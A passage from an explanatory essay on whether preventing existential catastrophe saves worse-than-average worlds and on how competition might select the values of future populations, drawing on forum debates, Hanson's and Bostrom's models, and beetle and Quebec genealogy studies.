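Cov(d, V) is the covariance between the risk removed and the value of the future. It is negative if the programme removes more risk in worse worlds, positive if it removes more in better ones, and zero if d and V are unrelated. When the programme removes all the risk of war, the covariance is −63 and the average d is 10 percentage points, so S is 3 − 63/10 = −3.3.

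TianyiQ, a commenter on Trammell's post, observed that E also differs from one catastrophe to another, since a pandemic might leave possible successors to humanity and the break-up of the Earth would leave none. Another commenter recalled a related idea from Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes. If civilization recovers quickly from a collapse, it may be better for a violent civilization to destroy itself before it has the technology to wipe out whole species.

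### Are dangerous worlds worse worlds?

World selection can make risk reduction harmful only if the future would be worse than extinction under at least one hypothesis. Otherwise it just makes the benefit smaller. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, Forethought, 2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, its future will be 19% as good as the best feasible one, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, its future will be only 1% as good as the best, and the risk is 38%. The average future is therefore 10% as good as the best. But if a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and its expected future is only 1.9% as good as the best. Reducing the risk is therefore about a fifth as valuable as the average future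 would suggest.

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that danger and low value tend to go together, because a world in need of saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, poorly directed or vulnerable in the long run. He sees little reason to expect that worlds we manage to improve are especially likely to perish, so he thinks world selection favours work on improving the future. In the notes to *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, he and Trammell allow that on some moral views reducing existential risk could even have negative value, because dangerous worlds may also carry more risk of threats and of suffering on an astronomical scale. In August 2025, in the forum discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill wrote that the future is more likely to have negative expected value in worlds where someone has successfully reduced existential risk.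 These concessions come from people who think the future is good in expectation, but they rest on plausibility, not data.

Worlds at higher risk can also be better than average if they survive. Forethought gives the example of how much AI capability a given amount of computation can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI could become dangerous very quickly, which raises the risk that it takes over, but a surviving civilization could also produce more value with its computers. Preventing an AI takeover would then tend to save better worlds than average. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, but call this debatable. Competition between companies and between countries may be similar, since it makes people take risks and has also driven much of human progress.

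A world that needs saving once will probably need saving again, a point *The Basic Case for Better Futures* credits to the philosopher David Thorstad. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. Continuing danger makes it less valuable to save a good world and less harmful to save a bad one, because either may end soon anyway. If a rescued violent world would last only long enough to be worth −0.4 instead of −4, S in the war example would be about +0.1. The argument that S is negative therefore needs worlds that are dangerous now and later become durable without becoming any kinder.

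### Accidents, and people who change

Several people who replied to Trammell in 2018 doubted that a catastrophe would reveal much about the future. One objected that much of the risk seems to come from accidents, which are not proof that the future will be violent. Trammell answered that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would still save a disproportionate number of violent worlds if any of its work dealt with deliberate attacks. But he accepted that its work might not differ much from asteroid defence.

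In the war example, accidents would have to make up slightly more than half of the average risk for S to become positive. This assumes that accidental war adds the same extra risk under both hypotheses, and that the programme reduces deliberate and accidental war by the same fraction. S then becomes positive once the extra risk exceeds 11 percentage points, which brings the total risk to 12% in peaceful worlds and 30% in violent ones. The assumption of equal accidental risk is generous, because violent worlds would probably keep more weapons ready to fire, and each of those weapons could go off by mistake. Improving early-warning systems mostly prevents wars that nobody wants, so it should save more ordinary worlds than a programme aimed at deliberate attacks.

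Another commenter argued that human behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, differs between people and can change. Culture seems to affect even how easily people fall for optical illusions. If someone was about to start a nuclear war, that is good evidence about how people behave now, but much weaker evidence about how they will behave after centuries of research into changing behaviour, and perhaps changes to human biology. Trammell agreed that this was a good reason not to put much weight on his nuclear example, but maintained that beliefs about technology or many other things could create the same kind of dependence. The commenter replied that most of those things depend on human psychology, and so could also change.

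If every world, peaceful or violent, has the same chance of ending up with the other type's future, the average future is still worth +3, but a world's present level of violence predicts its future less well. S becomes positive once the chance of switching exceeds about 26%. That threshold seems easy to exceed over millions of years, unless something fixes people's values early on, such as a government that can't be overthrown.

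The same commenter compared Trammell's reasoning to letting a child keep a gun on the grounds that, if something goes wrong, the child would always have been reckless. The comparison is fair if the child would grow up, but less reassuring if growing up depends on the child's own good judgment. The argument from option value has the same problem, and world selection makes it worse, because 95% of the saved worlds in the war example are violent. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post, recommends working to improve the future humanity would have if it survived, and explicitly does not recommend raising extinction risk.

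### Rescue as good news

Successful prevention might be a good sign about the society that achieves it. One commenter asked Trammell why a decision to restrain malicious people now should not count as evidence that others will restrain them in future. A society that can agree on arms control and keep to it probably has other virtues.

The formula allows for a programme that works better in some worlds than in others, because it weights worlds by the risk removed, not by the risk they face. Suppose the war-prevention programme removes half the risk in peaceful worlds and a twentieth in violent ones. It then removes 0.5 percentage points in peaceful worlds and 0.95 in violent ones. Violent worlds face 19 times the risk, but the programme removes only 1.9 times as much there. That ratio is below the threshold of 2.5, and S is about +0.8. However, a capable society would probably have dealt with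 the danger without extra help, in which case an additional donation or career matters mostly where everyone else has failed.

Programmes that reduce risk by improving people have an advantage here. In reply to a commenter who favoured widening moral concern, Trammell noted that such work disproportionately saves good worlds, because it lowers existential risk only if it first makes people better. An effort to make people more peaceful works in a similar way, whereas a missile treaty could succeed without changing anyone's character.

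A more basic objection is that the long-run value of the future may depend mostly on very general facts, such as people's tendency to seek happiness more often than its opposite, and hardly at all on details such as the level of violence. If so, V is similar under every hypothesis, and the covariance is close to zero however much the risks differ. If the futures are worth +4 and +2 instead of +10 and −4, for example, the average is still +3, and the worlds saved from war are worth +2.1. Trammell thought a full analysis might well confirm this view, but that it was better to do the analysis than to assume the answer. He agreed with the reply that some people could do the philosophy while most worked on preventing catastrophes that would end it.

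### AI that is almost right

One commenter guessed that careful study of world selection would shift attention from nuclear risk to AI. Within AI safety, the commenter expected less emphasis on methods that might produce "almost aligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals are close to, but not quite, what people want. Writers who prioritize preventing suffering have similar worries, though the commenter expected a much less extreme adjustment than theirs.

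An AI indifferent to people and other minds might fill space with machines that feel nothing, an outcome worth roughly zero. An AI that had learned part of what people value might create vast numbers of conscious minds and then treat them badly. A method that turns total failure into partial success could therefore replace a neutral outcome with a terrible one. This goes beyond world selection, because the method affects what the surviving world is like as well as which worlds survive. But the practical question is similar, because in both cases the futures that a safety effort only just rescues may be much worse than those that were never in danger.

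Lukas Gloor, one of the suffering-focused writers whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quoted, used the same reasoning more constructively in the discussion of Trammell's post. He argued that alignment research makes the most difference if the problem is neither very easy nor very hard. In those worlds, some people would build misaligned AI unless the research reached them. The research should therefore be worth more when combined with efforts to make developers care more about safety.

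### Whether one's own choice counts as evidence

Trammell also asks whether people should treat their own decision to reduce existential risk as evidence about the world they live in. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that a person would most like to learn they had chosen.

Suppose a potential donor would fund the war-prevention programme in 80% of peaceful worlds and 20% of violent ones, and that the programme would remove all the risk of war. A donor who funds it should then raise their estimate of the probability that the world is peaceful from 50% to 80%, which makes the expected value of the future +7.2. A donor who refuses should lower that estimate to 20%, which makes the expected value about −0.6. Evidential decision theory therefore favours funding the programme. But the donation can't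 change human psychology, so under causal decision theory the probability stays at 50% for both choices. The expected value is then +3 for funding and +3.33 for refusing, which favours refusing.

In practice the evidence would probably be weaker. Donors who already know their own sympathies learn little more by acting on them, and a choice based on an unusual theory about saved worlds is weak evidence about the rest of humanity.

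World selection doesn't depend on which theory is right. Gloor wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's contribution is pivotal. But in worlds where the programme doesn't affect whether humanity survives, it makes no difference apart from its costs and side effects, so those worlds cancel out when either theory is used to compare acting with not acting. The theories differ only on whether the choice should also change the probabilities used in the comparison.

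### What could be measured

Research could inform some of the inputs. Historians could classify wars and near-misses by cause, separating deliberate aggression from false alarms and technical failures, to help estimate the share of the risk that comes from accidents. In the war example, that share has to exceed about half before the sign changes. Historians could also help test whether violence is a lasting trait by checking whether places that were unusually violent in one century remained so in later ones, and what had changed where they did not. According to one of Trammell's commenters, the psychologist Steven Pinker attributes the historical decline of violence mainly to trade, social norms and women's growing power, and holds that human instincts stayed much the same.

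The number of people who want to cause mass harm is another partly measurable input. If a defence against bioterrorism prevents extinction, someone must have been willing and able to cause it. A commenter suggested that in such a world it might be better to invest in defences against malicious people, whatever technology they use. Pinker argues that these people are rare, since individual terrorism is easy but few attempt it. For example, a single poisoning in a pharmacy could set off a $100 million recall. Another commenter replied that past rates are a poor guide, because new technology keeps reducing the skill an attacker needs.

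All of this evidence comes from one world, so comparisons between countries or centuries have to substitute for comparisons between possible worlds. The causes of ordinary wars may also differ from the causes of a war that would kill everyone. The values of the futures are even harder to estimate. Even a complete history of war wouldn't show whether a violent species that survived for millions of years would have a future worth −4 or +1. If it were +1, the worlds saved from war would be worth +1.45 on average, and no difference in risk, however large, could make that average negative.

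One commenter doubted that the subject was worth more than a few days' study, because it soon leads to questions such as whether a society recovering from near-extinction would be better or worse placed to build a great future. Gloor wrote in 2022 that he often used Trammell's reasoning when comparing ways to improve the long-term future, but was not sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion.

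## Models of how competition selects the values of future populations

Value selection, unlike world selection, happens within a world that has survived. It favours groups that want to expand, so someone can believe that people today are decent and still doubt that most future people will be like them.

Reasoning about which civilizations survive and spread has led people to opposite conclusions. In 1983, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves with their weapons, so the ones that last long enough to colonize the galaxy are the least aggressive. A year later, Michael Papagiannis predicted a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations", because only those that gave up endless material growth would survive. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes both as examples of astronomers' intuitions about society.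 Hanson, an economist, wanted to replace such intuitions with a formal model, and in his model whoever travels fastest wins.

### A race for empty stars

In Hanson's model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed, which is a probe that can found a colony, lands at an oasis. The colony grows and then launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in what they want, or their wants can change, and each colony acts on its own. Separate waves of colonization start far enough apart that the fastest colonists have time to pull ahead within each wave. For simplicity, technology has stopped improving and colonists are indifferent to risk.

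The number of surviving offspring that a colony can expect is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

where R(s) is what the colony can spend on seeds after growing for a time s, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of launches it takes for one seed to survive the trip. If the next oasis is at distance x and seeds travel at speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v, and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T.

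Suppose one seed in 500 survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds will have two surviving offspring on average. A neighbour that launches as soon as it has slightly more than 500 will average slightly more than one, but its offspring will land earlier and find the next oases empty. After many generations, the neighbour's descendants are far ahead and still increasing in number. Competition at the front therefore uses up any surplus that colonists could turn into speed, until on average only one of each colony's seeds survives to found another.

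The race to colonize space can also justify enormous spending on each seed. If the chance of destruction is the same for every light-year travelled, making seeds twice as tough reduces the number of launches needed to its square root, for example from a trillion to a million. Colonists at the front would then pay up to a million times as much for each seed.

Hanson concludes that colonists at the front of an expansion, once it is far from its origin, will mainly value whatever keeps them at the front. Colonists who fall behind but keep the same preferences will hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

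Hanson assumes that the race has already lasted long enough for no other behaviour to pull ahead, and works out what the front looks like. His model therefore doesn't show how many generations this takes, or whether a race that humans started would last that long. He also leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, which could matter a great deal. The volume a wave reaches grows with the cube of its speed, so a second wave at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half as much space, and the first wave would have left many slow-growing resources unused.

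The model also does not include anyone's welfare. In it, very few colonists stay far behind the front, so taken literally it describes a large region with little happiness or suffering.

### Costs that compound and costs that don't

How severely competition punishes a moral scruple depends on whether the scruple costs something once or in every generation. Suppose two lineages start out equal and one gives up 1% of its growth in each period to take precautions, so that it multiplies by 0.99 times as much as its rival. After n periods its size relative to the rival is

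0.99^n

which is about a half after 69 periods and about a hundredth after 460. The precaution looks trivial in any one period, but it almost eliminates the lineage's share of the total. The result depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. If the rival grows by 5% per period and the cautious lineage by 4.95%, which is 1% off the growth rate, the same decline takes about 9,700 periods.

A single delay reduces the volume a civilization reaches by much less. Suppose a civilization has a billion years to expand at close to the speed of light, but spends the first 1,000 working out how to do it well. It loses a millionth of its expansion time. Volume grows with the cube of time, so it loses about three millionths of the volume. A delay of ten million years would reduce the volume by only about 3%.

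These figures are based on the assumption that nobody else is waiting to leave from the same place. If a rival group sets out from the same solar system at the same speed and doesn't wait, it reaches every star 1,000 years earlier, and the careful group finds them all occupied. A united civilization whose nearest rival starts 100 million light-years away loses very little by waiting, because the delay moves the border between them by only 500 light-years.

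Speed also matters less for selection when everyone is already traveling close to the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of that speed takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy but increases the volume reached by less than 3%.

The effect of a competitive disadvantage also depends on the number of generations. If seeds travel 100 light-years at a time, 460 generations take them 46,000 light-years, less than half the width of the Milky Way, so a disadvantage of 1% per generation would be decisive within one galaxy. But if probes fly directly to distant galaxies and an expansion needs only three generations, the same disadvantage adds up to 3%. The technical report *Space races* draws this contrast between Hanson's many short hops, which give evolutionary pressure time to work, and long-range settlement with few generations. It adds that its long-range model is not designed for maximum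 speed, so competition among the settlers might lead to other strategies.

### Losing what makes life worth living

Competition could change a population's values without anyone leaving the solar system. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways evolution could keep producing more intelligent and complex life while eliminating everything we care about.

In the first scenario, people learn to copy their minds into computers, and later to separate those minds into modules. An "upload" who hires one module for arithmetic, another for language and a third for decisions gets more done than one who keeps a complete mind, so uploads with complete minds lose out over time. The economy might end up full of highly capable systems, none of them conscious, and produce great wealth that nobody can enjoy. In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive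 work, because friendship, games and art no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom argues that present conditions are a poor guide to the future, because people are not adapted to them. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers within days, faster than any economy could grow, so their average income would fall to around subsistence level unless something limited copying.

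Some enjoyable behaviour might survive as a signal. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, and humour or music may similarly signal a good mind. Bostrom doubts that signalling will preserve these behaviours. Uploads may not reproduce sexually, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly with fewer resources. The signals that remain might also be worthless in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

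Agents who keep consciousness and enjoyment, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic, could lose the competition by dying out. They could also survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's resources shrinks towards nothing. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because others would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. He wants to replace confidence in evolutionary progress with agnosticism, and does not claim that either scenario is the default.

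### Selection at two levels

Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, generalized Hanson's idea. Some values lead their holders to colonize more than other values do, so other things being equal, those values will be more common among the most powerful civilizations than among civilizations in general. Buhler argues that within a civilization, the agents whose values best suit survival, replication and expansion gradually come to control most of its resources, and that between civilizations, those with the most expansionist values end up with the most territory.

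Buhler expects selection within civilizations to matter far more than selection between them, unless a civilization locks in its values before competition has had time to change them. In that case, only selection between civilizations remains.

Buhler's claim that the thesis is trivially true covers only the direction of the effect. He is uncertain how strong the effect is, and gives two reasons why selection within a civilization could be more intense than people expect. The first is that advanced AI could make selection faster. The second is that people today live in what Hanson has called a "dream time", when they are rich enough to survive with almost any values, and this period may end once a civilization devotes itself to expansion.

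Natural and cultural evolution have presumably already favoured expansion among our ancestors. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, uses this to question people's present judgments about the far future.

### Is compassion a handicap?

In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023), Buhler argues that this kind of selection works especially strongly against concern for suffering. He imagines two groups competing for the same territory. Both value pleasure, but only one minds suffering. If careless expansion causes 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the group that minds suffering has a reason to slow down and look for a safer method, while its rival does not. Buhler calls the ratio, here 2/10, the disvalue penalty, and expects groups with a higher penalty to lose.

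A high penalty slows a group down only if the group can't postpone its caution. Carl Shulman, whom Buhler cites, argued in 2012 that people who want to create happy lives can spread almost as fast as people who only want to spread. He compares two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. The Eudaimonians first put everything into speed, exactly as the Locusts do, and create happy lives only when there are no more galaxies to reach.

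The only extra thing the Eudaimonians carry during the race is a set of instructions. A self-replicating probe already has to carry a vast amount of astronomical and technical information, and Shulman suggests that the instructions might add a billionth to it and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is negligible compared with variation in the distances between stars. Even a trillionth would eventually decide the race if space were endless and full of resources, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact until then.

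Hanson broadly agreed in his reply to Shulman, provided the Eudaimonians control a large part of the initial frontier and have the foresight and self-control to wait.

Buhler finds some of Shulman's assumptions poorly supported but accepts much of the argument where a group only wants to create something good. He thinks it works less well for a group that wants to prevent something bad, because that group has to prepare for conflicts with other civilizations before meeting them, and decide in advance whether the computer programs that help it colonize might suffer. It also has more to fear from a corruption of its values, since a small error in a plan to create happy minds could produce miserable ones. People who care about suffering also tend to doubt that colonizing space is a good idea, and may feel worse about suffering they cause than about suffering they fail to prevent.

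Some of these precautions would put a group at a greater disadvantage than others. Planning for conflict and designing secure values are mostly research, which a united civilization could complete before leaving, with only a small delay. Avoiding programs that suffer could be a permanent disadvantage if such programs did the work better, which nobody knows, and it would then compound like the 1% above. Doubts about colonizing at all would be the most serious handicap, because a group that stays at home gets no new territory.

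Concerned people could join the expansionists and argue for caution from within. Buhler expects them to have little success, because they would slow the project down and it would gradually lose all but those who didn't push very hard for caution.

Several people who commented on the post doubted that the conflict between compassion and expansion is so simple. One pointed out that religious people spend a lot of time on practices that don't seem designed to help them spread, yet appear to have more children. Buhler answered that religions might have spread less if believers had worried more about the suffering of the people they were trying to convert. Another commenter cited the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its errors. Such a society would make both moral and scientific progress, and would eventually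 overtake a dogmatic one. If Deutsch is right, the values that prevail in the very long run may include some that we admire, although a society can welcome criticism in physics and still remain indifferent to farm animals for a long time.

### How strong is the selection?

CMD, a commenter on the same post, gave two reasons to expect weaker effects. First, the long-term future is so hard to predict that nobody should treat any single factor as dominant without evidence, such as its success in explaining the past. Second, strong selection doesn't generally make everything alike, since biological and cultural evolution have both produced great variety under similar pressures.

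Charlie_Guthmann replied that the claim concerns only one dimension. Nobody could list a rainforest's species from a photograph, but it would be much easier to predict that most of them are selfish or care only about close relatives. This is a good answer to the point about variety, but it does not answer the point about strength, and CMD asked for empirical work to estimate that strength.

A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* guessed that selection is extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them, because selection requires many different agents competing for a long time. The commenter thought the people now trying to control advanced AI seemed more power-seeking than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the race has barely begun, since nobody has started colonizing space. His reply is reasonable, but it also means that weak selection today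 is not evidence against his thesis.

Another commenter thought that the strength of selection depends on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. Civilizations that refuse to create programs that suffer will fall behind if every route requires it, but if there are many routes, they can choose one that doesn't.

### Ending the race

Selection stops if something ends the competition, and Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The obvious method is to enforce property rights in empty territory, so that nobody gains by rushing. In a March 1998 message to Wei Dai, a commenter on his paper, Hanson explained why this would be difficult at the frontier. Colonization without property rights already moves at the fastest sustainable speed, so rules that had any effect would slow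 it down. If someone broke the rules and got ahead, the resources needed to catch them would grow exponentially with their lead.

It may be easier to stop people before they leave. Charlie_Guthmann suggested that if a valuable island appeared in the ocean today, countries would probably not let any one country claim it, and that governments could likewise prevent unlicensed colonization of space. They might also send probes that only guard territory. But if a single group escaped, enforcement might fail permanently.

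Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. One is to prevent dangerous competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate random copying mistakes, but values can also change through learning, or when minds are combined in new ways. Some people alive now would probably copy themselves many times and give up leisure if they could, so the initial population already contains such competitors. The other way is to change which kinds of agents succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing complete minds.

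No single country could maintain such a policy, because less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It could delay space colonization until it had a way to make colonists and their descendants obey its basic laws. But he warns that creating a singleton might increase the risk of permanent global oppression. A society that locked in its values early would face a similar danger, because lock-in would end selection while preserving whatever values prevailed at the time.

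### From selection to harm

Showing that competition selects values does not show that human survival would do more harm than good. That conclusion needs at least four more premises:

| Premise | Who asserts it |
|---|---|
| Competition lasts long enough to determine which values prevail | Hanson assumes it in his model; Bostrom and Buhler treat it as a possibility |
| Good values slow their holders down, and acting on them can't wait | Buhler argues this for concern about suffering; Shulman denies it for the wish to create happy lives |
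| The winners' world contains more bad than good | None of these four writers |
| What would follow human extinction is better than the winners' world | None of these four writers |

The third premise assumes a lot. Bostrom's unconscious economy would be worth roughly nothing. If the probability of ending up there is q and the future is otherwise worth +10, survival has an expected value of 10 × (1 − q), which is never negative. If competition instead led to a world worth −5 with probability q, the expected value of survival would be negative once q exceeded two thirds.

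Buhler's own example doesn't supply the premise either. In it, careless expansion produces 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of value. His units already reflect how much the suffering matters, so the careless group's future is worth +8 and would be bad only if suffering exceeded 10. He does mention an extreme case in which agents come to value suffering, perhaps because it makes joy feel real. One commenter suggested that strong selection might reduce suffering from conflict, since fewer powerful agents would care about suffering. Buhler agreed that this seemed likely if agents became indifferent to suffering, but not if they came to value it. He added that indifferent agents could still cause suffering by accident.

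On the fourth premise, Buhler argues that the same selection would act on any aliens who took humanity's place. This would bring S and E closer together and make preventing extinction less important, but not harmful. He makes an exception for some cases of extinction through AI, because an uncontrolled AI might keep other civilizations out. He recommends putting more effort into preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, since our successors may neglect it.

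Phil Torres goes further, arguing that colonizing space would have adverse consequences. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that the risk of vast suffering belongs in the discussion but calls his Hobbesian picture of space largely flawed. It argues that the greater danger is that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future.

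### What the models predict

Hanson predicted what astronomers could find if a wave of colonization has already passed Earth. There should be a "wall" of fresh activity at some distance, perhaps very far away. Resources that support rapid growth should be rarer nearby than we would expect from ordinary physics. There may be abandoned mines and launchers where those resources used to be, and the remains of failed seeds drifting through space.

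The model allows a star system like ours to sit untouched in a large region that colonists have left, so a quiet sky does not count against it. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars that found less than 1% of each star's light being intercepted. He attributes this to projects to collect starlight growing too slowly to interest colonists in a hurry. But the survey also fits the simpler view that no wave of colonists ever came. Only the wall, the missing resources or the debris would distinguish the two explanations, and we would learn more from finding them about how colonists behave than about whether their lives are good.

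The models also yield predictions about populations that people can study now. Values that help their holders multiply should become more common with each generation if children tend to share their parents' values. The increase should be larger where competitors are more numerous and more independent, and smaller where a common authority limits what anyone can win by competing. If Buhler is right about compassion, groups that give up advantages to avoid causing suffering should shrink relative to otherwise similar groups that don't, and should do so faster where resources are scarce.

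Human history is a difficult case for that last prediction. Our ancestors lived close to subsistence for most of it, with no dream time to protect unprofitable values, and yet many of their descendants care about the suffering of strangers and animals. Compassion may have helped groups cooperate, in which case it could survive intense competition in the future. Or it may have spread beyond relatives and allies only when people were rich enough, in which case it should weaken as incomes fall back towards subsistence.

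## Selection measured in real and simulated populations

Value selection requires people who hold different values, children or followers who adopt those values, and some connection between a value and how far its holders spread. Researchers have observed this general kind of selection in beetles, family trees and populations of AI agents. None of them was studying existential risk, so their results are evidence about the mechanism, not about humanity's far future. The traits they measured also differ, to varying degrees, from the wish to expand and concern about suffering, which are the traits that matter here.

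### Beetles at the edge of their range

In Hanson's model of space colonization, the fastest colonists pull ahead and their descendants fill the front. Biologists have a similar theory about animals, called spatial sorting. The individuals that travel farthest end up together at the edge of a species' range and mate with each other. If the tendency to travel is hereditary, their offspring travel farther still. Animals at the edge may also have more offspring, because food is plentiful where few others have arrived.

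In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) tested this with bean beetles. Each of their 18 landscapes was a row of 144 Petri dishes joined by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish. They released 50 beetles at one end, gave each generation two hours to disperse, and then closed the tubes while the beetles bred. In nine landscapes, the beetles bred wherever they had stopped. In the other nine, the experimenters pooled all the beetles after they dispersed and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. This shuffling stopped fast beetles from gathering at the front.

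After ten generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average. Their descendants also dispersed farther when the experimenters raised both groups under the same conditions, so the difference was hereditary. The two groups did not differ in how fast they reproduced.

*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) describes a similar experiment with flour beetles in 60 landscapes over eight generations. The unshuffled populations spread 6% faster than the shuffled ones (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 11.6%). In uncrowded conditions, beetles descended from the front dispersed 92% more than those from the core of the same populations and 35% more than shuffled beetles, though the interval for the second figure just includes zero. The beetles from the front also reproduced 9.9% more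 slowly than shuffled beetles.

Selection for speed doesn't explain the slower reproduction, which is a disadvantage at the front. It also doesn't seem to be a trade-off for travelling farther, because the two traits were almost uncorrelated. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues think the most likely cause is "gene surfing", in which a few individuals start each new settlement at the front and whatever genes they happen to carry, including harmful ones, spread with their descendants.

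Luck also made the expansions less predictable. In Ochocki and Miller's experiment, speed varied 41 times as much among the unshuffled populations as among the shuffled ones, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Humanity would expand only once, or a few times. If its expansion resembled the beetles', the values at the front could depend heavily on who happened to leave first, even if selection favoured expansionist values on average.

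Ochocki and Miller mention a study of plants that reproduce asexually, in which evolution made expansions less variable. They suggest that when lineages don't mix, the fastest one takes over. Digital minds that reproduce by copying themselves, like Bostrom's uploads, wouldn't mix either, so luck might matter less in their expansion.

Evidence from the wild is less direct. According to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, most field studies infer dispersal from how fast a whole population spreads, or from differences in bodies and behaviour between places. A proper test has to compare populations from a single spread that share a genetic background, according to the review *The evolutionary dynamics of biological invasions*.

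The beetle experiments support the simplest part of the argument, that whatever moves fastest accumulates at the front of an expanding population. The effect was small after eight or ten generations, but it appeared even though the populations started with only the variation already in a laboratory stock. The nearest human equivalent of the selected trait is a wish to expand, and beetles have nothing comparable to human scruples about how to expand.

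### Families on the Quebec frontier

Human settlers provide a closer comparison. In *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage* (2011), Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues used the family trees of more than a million people to reconstruct the spread of settlement in Quebec between 1686 and 1960. They found that most of the present population of the Saguenay Lac-Saint-Jean region descends from people who lived on or near the moving edge of settlement, and that those ancestors contributed more to later generations than people behind the edge did.

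Women on the frontier married about a year earlier than women in the settled core, according to Science Codex's *Evolution during human colonizations*. They had 15% more children and 20% more children who themselves married. The second figure matters more for selection, because in this society people who never married would have left few descendants. If that 20% advantage held in each of the roughly nine generations that the records cover, a family that always stayed on the frontier would end up with about five times as many descendants as one that always stayed in the core (1.2^9 ≈ 5.2). Few families would have stayed on the frontier that long, since it kept moving and left most people behind.

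Laurent Excoffier, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to the good farmland still available on the frontier, which let couples marry young. Fertility also ran in families on the frontier but not in the core, which surprised the anthropologist Henry Harpending, according to Scientific American's *Why Pioneers Breed Like Rabbits*. A possible explanation is that people inherited a tendency to have large families but could act on it only where they had enough land.

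None of this shows that the frontier selected for particular values. Almost any family that moved there might have had more children, whatever it believed. To show selection for a value, researchers would have to find that people who held it were more likely to move to the frontier, and that their children kept it. Family trees alone can't show this, because they record births and marriages but not beliefs.

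*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* found that people who came to Quebec after the 1750s started more new family lines than the first settlers did, but contributed much less to the population's later genetic make-up. The territory was crowded by then, and many of the later immigrants failed to settle. This fits Hanson's assumption that empty places belong to whoever gets there first. But it also suggests that the people who start an expansion could shape its population for centuries without any further selection among their descendants.

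Natural selection may also have been weaker on the Quebec frontier. Genes to Genomes' *the genomic downside of greener pastures* describes a 2018 study by Stephan Peischl and colleagues, which found signs of relaxed selection among recent settlers. This could help explain why some inherited disorders are more common in the newer parts of Quebec. Where land is plentiful, people can prosper despite traits that would hold them back elsewhere. Hanson's frontier is much harsher, because his colonists spend everything they have on reaching the next star first. Quebec had abundant land and no such race, and a space frontier might resemble either.

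### Large families and the children who leave them

Selection for fertility can happen without a frontier. If people who want many children pass that wish on, their share of the population should grow. Evidence about this is useful because wanting children is a kind of value. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* concludes that inherited difficulty in conceiving plays only a minor role in the link between parents' and children's family sizes, and describes growing interest in an inherited disposition to want children.

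The link between how many siblings people have and how many children they have is weak on average. Across surveys of developed countries, *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that each additional sibling was associated with about 4% more children among people aged 40 and over, or about 3% after adjusting for education and other background factors. Someone with five siblings would therefore have about 17% more children than someone with one (1.04^4 ≈ 1.17), even though the first person's parents had three times as many children as the second's. If only the number of siblings carried over, the difference would shrink to about 1% in the next generation. However, a national average can hide a small community in which nearly every child follows the parents' example.

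Estimates of the heritability of fertility vary widely. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports values from zero to just over 40% for the number of children people have and their age when they have their first. It warns that a figure from one population can't predict the figure in another. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 15% from a study of the intervals between births. In Iceland, heritability rose and fell considerably from decade to decade, and *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* found that it was lower when people had more children on average. If that pattern holds elsewhere, inheritance could matter more now that births are falling.

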